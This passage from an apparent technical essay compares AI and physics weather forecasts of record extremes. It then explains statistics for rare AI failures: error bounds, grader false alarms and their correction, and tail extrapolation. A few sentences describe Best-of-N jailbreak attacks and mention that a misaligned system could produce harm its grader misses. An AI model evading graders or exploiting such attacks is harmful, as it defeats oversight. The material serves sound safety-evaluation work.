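Here $\hat H(u)$ is the share of past severe outcomes at or below percentile $u$, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full correction). The relative probabilities below the threshold don't change. On eight standard datasets, PostTail generally improved tail calibration over both the original forecasts and standard recalibration, but with trade-offs in overall calibration and proper scores.

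### The case that AI fails on weather records

Most AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion, so they might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They counted a record whenever temperature or wind went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and month. Their main source was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It shows 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020.

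The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated record heat. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the highest values in the training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

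Zhang and colleagues say the difference arises because the laws of physics still hold in unprecedented weather, while a neural network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns. They expected probabilistic AI models to have the same weakness, because those models are trained on the same historical data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

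The researchers knew that judging forecasts only on observed records can reward exaggeration, and they responded with three findings. First, HRES's errors over all cases were similar in size to the AI models', so it did not seem to be inflating its forecasts. Second, HRES had a better trade-off between missed records and false alarms when the researchers varied the warning level. Third, HRES did better than GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record. Selecting cases by forecast in this way avoids that problem.

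### The case for probabilistic AI forecasts

The strongest objection is that a comparison on records partly measures a difference in what the forecasts are meant to represent. Developers trained the three AI models to give a single value with the smallest average error. If the error is squared, the best value is the average of the possible outcomes. When tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, that average is 39°C, which doesn't break a record of 40°C even though the chance of a record is 50%. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

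Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an error that grows with the record margin does not have to mean the forecasts are flawed. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation of the forecaster's dilemma, nothing caps the predictions, but the perfect forecaster still predicts too low, by 1.4 on average for outcomes above 1.64 and by 2.2 for outcomes above 3.

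Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore compared full probability forecasts in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The study has the same lead author as the work on training. It tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics-based simulations. It also included a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, because weather services usually correct raw output before issuing it. All forecasts were for land temperatures in 2022. A record again meant a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum, but here the maximum was also specific to the hour of the day.

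| Heat records | Physics ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records above every ensemble member, half a day to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The physics ensemble's probabilities implied 68 records for every 100 that occurred, compared with 139 for the corrected ensemble and 103 for WeatherNext 2. Both AI systems also passed the severity check, with percentiles spread almost evenly.

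The corrected ensemble is a real example of good overall calibration with poor calibration in the tail. Outcomes fell fairly evenly across its forecast percentiles, and its spread matched its typical error better than the AI systems' did. But it gave heat records almost 40% too much probability. The error grew as the threshold rose, with the occurrence ratio falling from 0.89 at the 90th percentile to 0.72 for records. A user who saw only the overall checks would have had no reason to doubt its warnings. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the bell curve used for the correction has too heavy a tail for record temperatures.

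The last row of the table covers only observed records, so a forecaster can lower the share that exceed every ensemble member simply by predicting more extreme heat. The corrected ensemble, which exaggerates extreme heat, does at least as well on this measure as the AI systems. The row supports the case for AI only together with the occurrence ratios and the Brier scores, which take false alarms into account.

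Wessel and colleagues also explain why HRES does so well when only record heat is scored. In those cases, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of the physics ensemble more than 80% of the time. Scoring only the records favours a forecast that sometimes runs hot over one that gives the average.

### How the choice of truth changes the ranking

The results above use the European Centre's operational analysis as the truth. This analysis is the Centre's best estimate of the weather when each HRES forecast starts. ERA5 is the obvious alternative, but the two often differ on where records occurred. In 2022 the analysis contained 795,818 heat records by this definition and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The analysis has a resolution of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, so they differ most over mountains.

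When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, most of the AI systems' advantage on records disappeared. They still had better Brier scores than the physics ensemble for forecasts valid at noon Greenwich time, but worse ones for midnight. Most of the deficit came from records that appear only in the operational analysis. The AI systems had given these a high probability, which counts as a success against the operational analysis but a false alarm against ERA5. The models had learned the peculiarities of their training data. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble on ERA5 but came last on the operational analysis.

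Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations offered a more independent test, although both datasets draw on station data. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at those lead times. A correction for errors in the observations also favoured the AI systems. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, against 62–63% for the physics ensemble. For anyone who needs a forecast for a particular place, these figures are more relevant than the 9–21% in the table.

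Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on a coarser grid with ERA5 as the main ground truth. Three of the four beat the physics ensemble on heat, cold and wind records at every lead time. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, beat it on temperature but not on wind. The researchers then raised the threshold for heat to two local standard deviations above the old record. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by 55% to 62%.

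Their occurrence ratios at that level were still poor. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast events by observed ones. Inverted to match the ratios above, their figures are 0.12 for the physics ensemble, 0.40 and 0.45 for two of the AI systems, and 1.47 and 1.56 for WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen. A system can therefore have a much better tail score than its rival while its probabilities are off by half or more. Only 28 cases crossed this threshold, some probably from the same heatwaves, so the exact ratios mean little. The records are also defined by ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from the physics ensemble's, so the ensemble may look worse than it is.

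A breakdown of the scores shows that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on ordinary heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it does little for people who want more warning of the records that do occur.

### What remains of the dispute

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study that favoured physics, helps to explain the conflict. It compares HRES with three single-value AI models on the same records. HRES tended to win when only the observed records were scored, and the AI models generally won under weighted scores that kept every case. The AI models missed more records, while HRES raised more false alarms, and the two kinds of score penalise these errors differently. Scoring only observed records ignores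 false alarms, whereas one weighted version of the squared error counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences came mainly from miscalibration, rather than from differences in the ability to tell extreme cases from ordinary ones. This suggests correcting the forecasts could remove much of the AI models' apparent weakness. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same recalibration to every model and found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. However, the recalibration used the same cases as the evaluation, so the results show the models' potential skill rather than the skill they achieved.

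For heat, evidence from two separate studies, supported by station readings, now favours probabilistic AI forecasts over the physics ensemble of 2022. Zhang and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who reads a single-value AI forecast as if it showed how hot the day could get. Their case is stronger for wind than for heat. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single-value forecasts for 2020, the ranking on heat and cold records reversed depending on the dataset used to measure the errors, but HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records under every combination of datasets.

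Neither side has settled whether AI can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world may have seen similar weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be limited in their ability to extrapolate, and they studied only one year and one variable. The European Centre has also increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022. The original study's team is now testing probabilistic AI models, according to Physics World.

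### Using the tail checks on AI confidence

Both checks apply to AI systems if the evaluator grades harm on a scale. Suppose a monitor gives each of 10,000 conversations a probability of no harm, minor harm, serious harm and catastrophic harm. Its forecasts imply 40 conversations with at least serious harm, and 42 occur, so the occurrence ratio is 1.05, close to the ideal of 1. The forecasts also imply that about 10% of those 42, or roughly four, will be catastrophic. If 12 are, the monitor estimates the frequency of serious harm well but greatly underestimates how often that harm is catastrophic. To run this test on a language model, the evaluator has to ask for the probability of each grade of harm, because a single confidence figure doesn't forecast severity.

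If the outcome is only harm or no harm, there is no severity to check, just the occurrence ratio. A monitor that states the base rate for every request scores perfectly on this ratio, as it does on the expected calibration error (ECE). Grading the harm by severity doesn't fix this. Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast that never varies is tail calibrated whenever its occurrence ratio approaches 1, so a monitor that always states the long-run frequency of each grade passes both the occurrence and severity checks.

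The evaluator therefore also needs to test discrimination, for example by measuring how often a harmful request gets a higher probability than a harmless one. The constant monitor does no better than chance on this test. Tail recalibration wouldn't improve discrimination, because a correction like PostTail's never reverses the order of the stated probabilities.

Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that an occurrence ratio near 1 doesn't establish calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The overall ratio can also be close to 1 when the ratio for some subset of cases is far from it. For the bold monitor from the comparison of proper scores, the ratio is 1.23 over all requests but about 20 among those it rated almost certainly safe. Evaluators should therefore calculate the ratio separately for different levels of stated probability, and again for each stratum chosen in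 advance.

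## Too few events and unreliable labels

The record contains few failures, and dividing it by stratum and stated probability leaves even fewer in each group. Someone also has to decide which cases count as failures. When real failures are rare, even a careful grader can report more false failures than real ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer says that a model is wrong once in 10,000 answers. An evaluator checks $n$ independent answers and finds no error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any $p$ that makes the chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies

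$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 30,000 answers without an error to support the developer's figure. A thousand error-free answers support only an error rate below about 1 in 333. The number needed rises to about 47,000 if the evaluator finds one error and about 63,000 if the evaluator finds two.

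Good systems often fail such a test. A model that errs on average once in 20,000 answers has half the error rate the developer claims, but it has only a 22% chance of giving 30,000 answers without an error.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the bound, $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, it gives about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because it reserves half of the 5% error probability for errors in the other direction.

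According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 sampled outputs per model typically contain no failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%. A developer who sees no failures before or after extra safety training therefore can't tell whether the training made failures rarer.

### How precise an occurrence ratio is

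Once some failures have occurred, an evaluator can estimate a rate instead of only bounding it. The occurrence ratio is $k/E$, where $k$ is the number of events observed and $E$ the number the forecasts implied. If the events are independent and each is unlikely, chance moves the count by about $\sqrt{k}$, so the relative standard error of the ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}/E}{k/E}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

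The next table shows what this means for a ratio of 1.5.

| Events observed | Events implied | Relative standard error | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 58% | 0.31–4.38 |
| 30 | 20 | 18% | 1.01–2.14 |
| 300 | 200 | 6% | 1.34–1.68 |

The middle row shows the AI agent that had 30 large losses when its forecasts implied 20. The interval barely excludes 1, so the evidence that the agent underestimates the risk of large losses is weak. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, an evaluator needs about 300,000 cases to match the precision of the bottom row.

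Even a few events can reveal a large error. Among the requests the bold monitor rated almost certainly safe, its forecasts implied that about one would be harmful, but 20 were. The interval for the ratio of actual to expected harmful requests runs from about 12 to 31.

### Consistency bars

Points on a reliability diagram stray from the diagonal by chance, furthest in bins with few cases. In 2007 Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed showing how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray. The evaluator assumes that every stated probability is correct, draws a random outcome for each forecast using that probability, and calculates how often the event occurs in each bin. After about a thousand repetitions, the evaluator draws a bar for each bin covering the middle 95% of its simulated frequencies. If the point for the actual outcomes falls outside its bar, that is evidence of miscalibration.

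Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 99% confidence. If it is calibrated, it should make about two errors, but chance could easily produce anything from none to five. The bar therefore runs from 97.5% to 100% accuracy, and a model that makes four errors, twice the expected number, stays inside it. With 20,000 answers, the bar narrows to 98.9% to 99.1%.

An ordinary error bar around the observed frequency would be misleading for a bin without errors. The usual formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero when $\hat p$ is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. A consistency bar avoids this because it is calculated from the stated probability.

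### Why a thousand paraphrases are not a thousand trials

All these calculations assume independent cases. A thousand paraphrases of one prompt are far from independent, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. If the outcomes within each group of $m$ related cases have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

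$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, a thousand paraphrases of a single prompt are worth about two independent prompts, and even with $\rho=0.1$ they are worth only about ten. In the extreme case, the prompt's subject alone decides whether the model fails. An evaluator who runs 1,000 paraphrases of each of 30 prompts without a failure then has 30 trials, not 30,000, and can only put the failure rate below about 10%.

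Nazeri and colleagues sample many replies to one fixed prompt, so their bound applies only to the chance of harm from that prompt.

Meteorologists have the same problem with heatwaves, which set records at thousands of neighbouring places for days in a row. When Wessel and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat, they used a moving-block bootstrap. They drew random blocks of five consecutive days from the year, allowing repeats, until they had as many days as the original, and then recalculated the scores. They did this 2,000 times and used the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval. Each block keeps all its locations together, so the method doesn't treat one heatwave as thousands of separate tests. Blocks of one or ten days led to the same conclusions.

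For an AI system, the block used in resampling might be a user, a conversation or a family of related prompts. But resampling can't replace missing events. If a record contains no failures, no resampled record will contain any either, so the interval will have zero width.

### How forecasters gain cases

Forecasters enlarge their samples in several ways, each resting on an assumption. The most common is to pool locations, as Herman and colleagues did when they scored storm outlooks for the whole contiguous United States. An evaluator who applies a pooled result to one place assumes that the forecasts are about equally good everywhere. This wasn't true of WeatherGen in Wessel and colleagues' study, where its 21% lead over the physics ensemble in Brier score for heat records shrank to 1–2% in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics.

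Using a longer record assumes that the forecasting system, the events and the way people record them haven't changed. Wessel and colleagues studied only 2022 because they had forecasts from all the systems for that year. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a long log usually covers several models.

Evaluators can also test at milder thresholds, where there are more events, and assume that performance there carries over to the extremes. For the physics ensemble, the occurrence ratio was 1.14 for temperatures above the local 90th percentile but 1.48 for records, so the milder test would have shown less than a third of the deviation from 1. For WeatherNext 2, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every threshold. Similarly, an evaluator could study minor dosing errors to learn about fatal ones, but would have to show that the model's confidence is equally trustworthy for both.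 Extrapolating to failures more severe than any observed requires further assumptions.

### Searching many strata

Testing strata separately avoids the assumption that they are alike, but some strata will look miscalibrated by chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests. An evaluator who has 20 strata would therefore test each at the 0.25% level.

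The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings, for example to 5%. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$. The results with the $i$ smallest p-values count as findings. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are large. The limits for these four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure accepts three findings, while Bonferroni would accept one.

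Wessel and colleagues used this procedure for 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, and found a significant difference from the physics ensemble in every one. The result therefore can't be due to selecting a lucky test from many. But all 420 tests use the same year of weather, so they can't show that the result would hold in another year.

Either correction makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose a stratum contains 100 answers stated at 99% confidence, and the true error rate is 2% instead of 1%. Without a correction, the result is significant only if there are at least four errors, which has a 14% chance of happening. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 strata, the threshold rises to six errors, and the chance of reaching it falls below 2%. A stratum without a significant result may therefore still be badly miscalibrated.

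An error-free record is also weaker evidence when there are many strata. To state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 in all of 100 strata at once, an evaluator needs $\ln(100/0.05)\approx7.6$ in the numerator instead of 3. This requires about 76,000 error-free answers in each stratum, or 7.6 million in total. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to test a few strata where errors could do the most harm.

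### When false reports outnumber real harms

Few organizations can pay people to read tens of thousands of answers, so evaluators often have another language model label them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and the labeling model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader reports harm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
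| Grader reports no harm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A perfectly calibrated system forecasts 100 harms here, but the grader reports 1,089. The occurrence ratio is 10.9, so the system seems to understate the risk by a factor of about 11. Recalibrating it to match the grader would make its correct forecasts about 11 times too high.

False flags outnumber missed harms when the true rate of harm is below the grader's false alarm rate divided by the sum of its two error rates. Here that threshold is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 9.1%. Above it, the grader reports too few harms. On a test set where 20% of cases are harmful, the same grader would report 18.8%, which is fairly accurate, so testing it on such a set would not reveal the elevenfold error.

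### Correcting for the grader's errors

If evaluators know how often the grader errs, they can work backwards. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harm, $h$ the grader's hit rate, $f$ its false alarm rate and $r$ the share of cases it flags. Then

$$r=h\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978.

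The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $h$ and $f$. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless cases and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, which gives the correct $f$ of 1%. If it had wrongly flagged nine, the corrected estimate would be 212 harms in 100,000, and if it had flagged eleven, the estimate would be negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

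$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{h(1-h)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of graded cases, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful cases that people checked. When harm is rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1, so nearly all the uncertainty about the grader comes from its false alarm rate. With 100 harmful cases checked, the formula gives:

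| Harmless cases checked by people | Standard error, harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 |
| 10,000 | 118 |
| 100,000 | 51 |
| Grader's error rates known exactly | 37 |

The true figure is 100, so people have to check more than 10,000 harmless cases to bring the standard error below it. If they ignored the grader and read 10,000 random cases instead, the standard error would be only 32. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected AI grader has its greatest advantage over human labels when about half the cases are positive. Even in their comparison of chatbot replies, none of seven graders was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini did so on an easier set.

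Flags that are too inaccurate for estimating how often harm occurs can still help people choose which cases to read. People could read all 1,089 flagged cases and find the 90 real harms. If they also read 3,000 random unflagged cases and found no harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 99 harms among all the unflagged cases. They would have read about 4,100 cases and could put the total number of harms between 90 and 189.

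A developer may only need to know whether the rate of harm is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit $\alpha$ on the true rate into a limit of $f+(h-f)\alpha$ on the share of flagged cases. For a limit of 0.1%, the example grader may flag at most 1.089% of cases. It would flag 1% of a harmless system's outputs, only 0.089 percentage points less than for a system at the limit.

### How often AI graders err

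A false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for many current graders. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 models judged conversations between people and AI companions and wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and GPT-5.4 26%. Even the lowest rate, 3%, would add about 3,000 false reports to the 100 real harms in the example. These conversations are harder to judge than most requests to a chatbot, so the rates may be lower for those requests.

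A grader's error rates in one setting may not hold in another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, one written with a memory of earlier tasks and one without. The grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (4.5%) but 112 of 678 with memory (16.5%). An evaluator who used the error rates from replies without memory to correct the results for replies with memory would estimate that 32% of the replies with memory were unsafe, while the annotator found 21%.

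Label reliability also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at explicit harms such as violence. Missed harms may not be random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that its grader fails to detect. Error rates measured on ordinary examples would then understate the number of missed harms.

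Attacks can exploit graders' false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people reviewed 6,642 replies to harmful requests, all flagged as harmful by an automatic grader, and judged many of them harmless. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. That overstates how badly they would do on ordinary replies, because one grader had already misjudged every harmless reply in the set. But false alarms still matter for "Best-of-N" attacks, which try up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the reply that looks most harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

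Comparing two models is also difficult because a grader's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by $J=h-f$, which is also its Peirce score. The variance of the corrected rate grows as $1/J^2$. On mathematics and biology questions, two graders had values of $J$ from 0.09 to 0.67. One of them, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. If evaluators assume the same error rates for both models, such a difference can make the worse model look better. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the correction favored the wrong model with high confidence.

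### Better estimates from the same labels

Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more stable. It starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and uses the grader only to adjust for luck in drawing that sample:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{all}}-r_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{human}}$ is the share of the sample that people labelled harmful, and $r_{\text{all}}$ and $r_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares the grader flagged in the full set and in the sample. A poor grader gets a $\lambda$ near zero, so it does little damage to the estimate, but it also helps little when events are rare. With the example grader, the best $\lambda$ lowers the variance by about 7% compared with the human-only estimate.

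PPI++ also assumes that the human-labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's older correction requires the grader's error rates to be the same in both sets, but not the rate of harm. If half the labelled cases are harmful and harm is rarer among the unlabelled ones, an evaluator can therefore use the older correction but not PPI++.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within limits derived from the human labels. A second version does this separately for cases with different levels of grader confidence. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and helped most when human labels were scarce. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical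 error about 16% smaller, which helps but isn't enough to make an estimate reliable when its standard error exceeds the failure rate.

### Scoring against faulty observations

Wrong labels can also favour a monitor that overstates the danger. On the example grader's labels, stating a 1.089% chance of harm for every case gets a better Brier score than stating the true 0.1%. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that when observations contain errors, proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations instead of the truth. Changes in the quality of observations over time can also hide real changes in the forecasts.

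Ferro's remedy is a corrected score whose expected value equals the score that the forecast would get against the truth. With $f$ for the chance of a false report and $u=1-h$ for the chance of a miss, the corrected Brier score is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{no harm reported:}&\quad p^2-\frac{f(1-2p)}{1-f-u}\\[4pt]\text{harm reported:}&\quad (1-p)^2+\frac{u(1-2p)}{1-f-u}\end{aligned}$$

For a monitor that states 0.1%, this gives −0.0112 for each case without a report and 1.11 for each case with one. Weighting these values by how often each occurs gives −0.0111 and 0.0121, which add up to the correct Brier score of 0.0010. Because the score is a small difference between two numbers more than ten times as large, a slight mistake in the error rates can cause an error larger than the score itself, as it can with the corrected count of harms.

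The correction also assumes that, for a given true outcome, label errors are independent of the forecast. Wessel and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails for heat records, because errors in both forecasts and observations are most likely near the threshold. They therefore estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. This removes the bias in the average score, but the score is no longer proper. They treat the results as only diagnostic where $1-f-u$ falls below 0.05.

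AI monitors and graders probably break the assumption too. A harmless question about killing mosquitoes may look dangerous to both, especially if they are versions of the same language model. The monitor then gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. To detect this, people need to label cases at several levels of the monitor's stated probability and measure the grader's errors at each level.

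### Events that nobody reports

Tornado records undercount events, which is the opposite of the example grader's error. In *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency by Accounting for Unreported and Underrated Tornadoes* (2022), Potvin, Broyles and colleagues estimate that people reported only 45% of the tornadoes in the central United States from 1975 to 2018, and that there were about three times as many strong tornadoes as the records show. Surveyors rate a tornado by the damage it does, so they can underrate a strong one that crosses empty fields. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of tornadoes would have an occurrence ratio of 0.45 and would seem to have predicted too many.

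We can't tell from the reports alone how many tornadoes went unreported, because many tornadoes with poor reporting produce the same counts as fewer tornadoes with good reporting. Potvin and colleagues therefore assume that people report every tornado where the population is dense enough, then estimate how much reporting drops in less populated areas. If surveyors underrate some strong tornadoes even in cities, the true number of strong tornadoes is higher than this method estimates.

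*If a Tornado Occurs in a Field and No One Sees it* splits the chance that a tornado is recorded into the chances that someone sees it, that a witness reports it and that the report enters an archive. These chances multiply, and harm from AI can go unrecorded for similar reasons. If users notice half of a chatbot's dangerous answers and report a tenth of those, and the company files 80% of the reports, its records contain 4% of the dangerous answers. An evaluator could estimate the missing share as Potvin and colleagues do. Experts would review every answer at a few clinics, and the evaluator would compare the rate of harm there with the rate in user reports elsewhere. This works only if the clinics' patients ask about the same kinds of problem as other users.

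## Estimating failure rates too low to count

A model that fails once in 10 million answers will still fail about 100 times in a billion. To show by counting that the rate is no higher than this, an evaluator would need about 30 million answers without an error, by the rule of three, and a grader reliable enough to check them all. For risks this low, the only practical way to check a stated probability is to compare it with an estimate. Some methods extrapolate from milder failures or near misses. Others deliberately make failures more likely and then correct the estimate for that.

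### How the largest values behave

Extreme value theory is the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Just as averages of many independent values usually follow a bell curve, the largest of many independent values follows one of three shapes after rescaling, under fairly general conditions. The Weibull shape applies to values with an upper limit, and the Fréchet shape applies to heavy tails, where the chance of exceeding a value falls slowly as the value rises. The Gumbel shape covers many cases in between, including values that themselves follow a bell curve.

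The Gumbel case is the simplest to extrapolate because, far enough into the tail, each equal step up in value divides the share of cases above that value by roughly the same factor. Suppose a river rises above 3 metres in one year in 10 and above 4 metres in one year in 100. Applying the same factor of 10 again, we would expect it to rise above 5 metres in one year in 1,000. If the tail is heavy, the river will exceed 5 metres more often than that, but if it bursts its banks at 4.5 metres, it may never reach 5. Records below 4 metres may fit all three possibilities about equally well.

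### From moderate rain to extreme rain

Forecasters can extrapolate hits and misses in the same way. Ferro, in *Verifying deterministic forecasts of extreme events*, first sets the warning threshold so that there are as many warnings as events, which gives both the same base rate $p$. Extreme value theory then implies that, for small $p$, a warning and an event coincide with probability $\kappa p^{1/\eta}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the hit rate:

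$$H=\kappa\,p^{1/\eta-1}$$

This is the power law that Stephenson and colleagues assumed when they designed the extreme dependency score, with $\delta=1/\eta-1$.

To estimate $\eta$, Ferro replaces each day's forecast with minus the logarithm of the share of forecasts that were higher, and does the same for the observed rain. A day in the top 10% of forecasts and the top 2% of observations gets 2.3 and 3.9. The smaller number, 2.3, is the level of rarity that both reached. Above a moderately high cut-off, these smaller numbers should become exponentially less common as they increase, and the rate of that decline gives $\eta$. Every day above the cut-off therefore contributes to the estimate, even if none was a disaster.

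For daily rainfall forecasts from the ERA-40 weather dataset, the fitted values are $\eta=0.81$ and $\kappa=1.16$. The formula gives a hit rate of 68% for rain heavy enough to occur on one day in 10, 39% for one day in 100 and 23% for one day in 1,000. Ferro also used less than two years of daily rainfall data from mid-Wales, a period in which a once-in-500-days downpour would happen about once. A hit rate counted from one event can only be 0% or 100%, but the fitted hit rate changes smoothly as the event gets rarer.

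An evaluator could use this method on an AI agent that predicts the size of its losses. They would fit $\eta$ to losses of thousands of dollars, then estimate what fraction of million-dollar losses the agent's warnings would catch. This assumes that the pattern in the smaller losses holds for the larger ones, which it won't if the largest losses come from a different kind of mistake. The estimate is also a hit rate calculated after adjusting the warning threshold, so it doesn't show whether the agent's stated probabilities are right.

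### Extrapolating from near misses

Many language model failures, such as giving instructions for a weapon, either happen or don't, so there are no milder versions to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that the query causes a failure on any one attempt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that it has refused a hundred times may still get a harmful reply on the next attempt.

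The evaluator measures $p$ for each of $m$ test queries and converts it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Only the ten highest scores matter for the forecast. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the evaluator estimates it at the $i$-th highest score as $i/(m+1)$ and fits a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The worst of $n$ queries in deployment should score about as high as the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S=1/n$ and solving gives

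$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Because the line is straight on this scale, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

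| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
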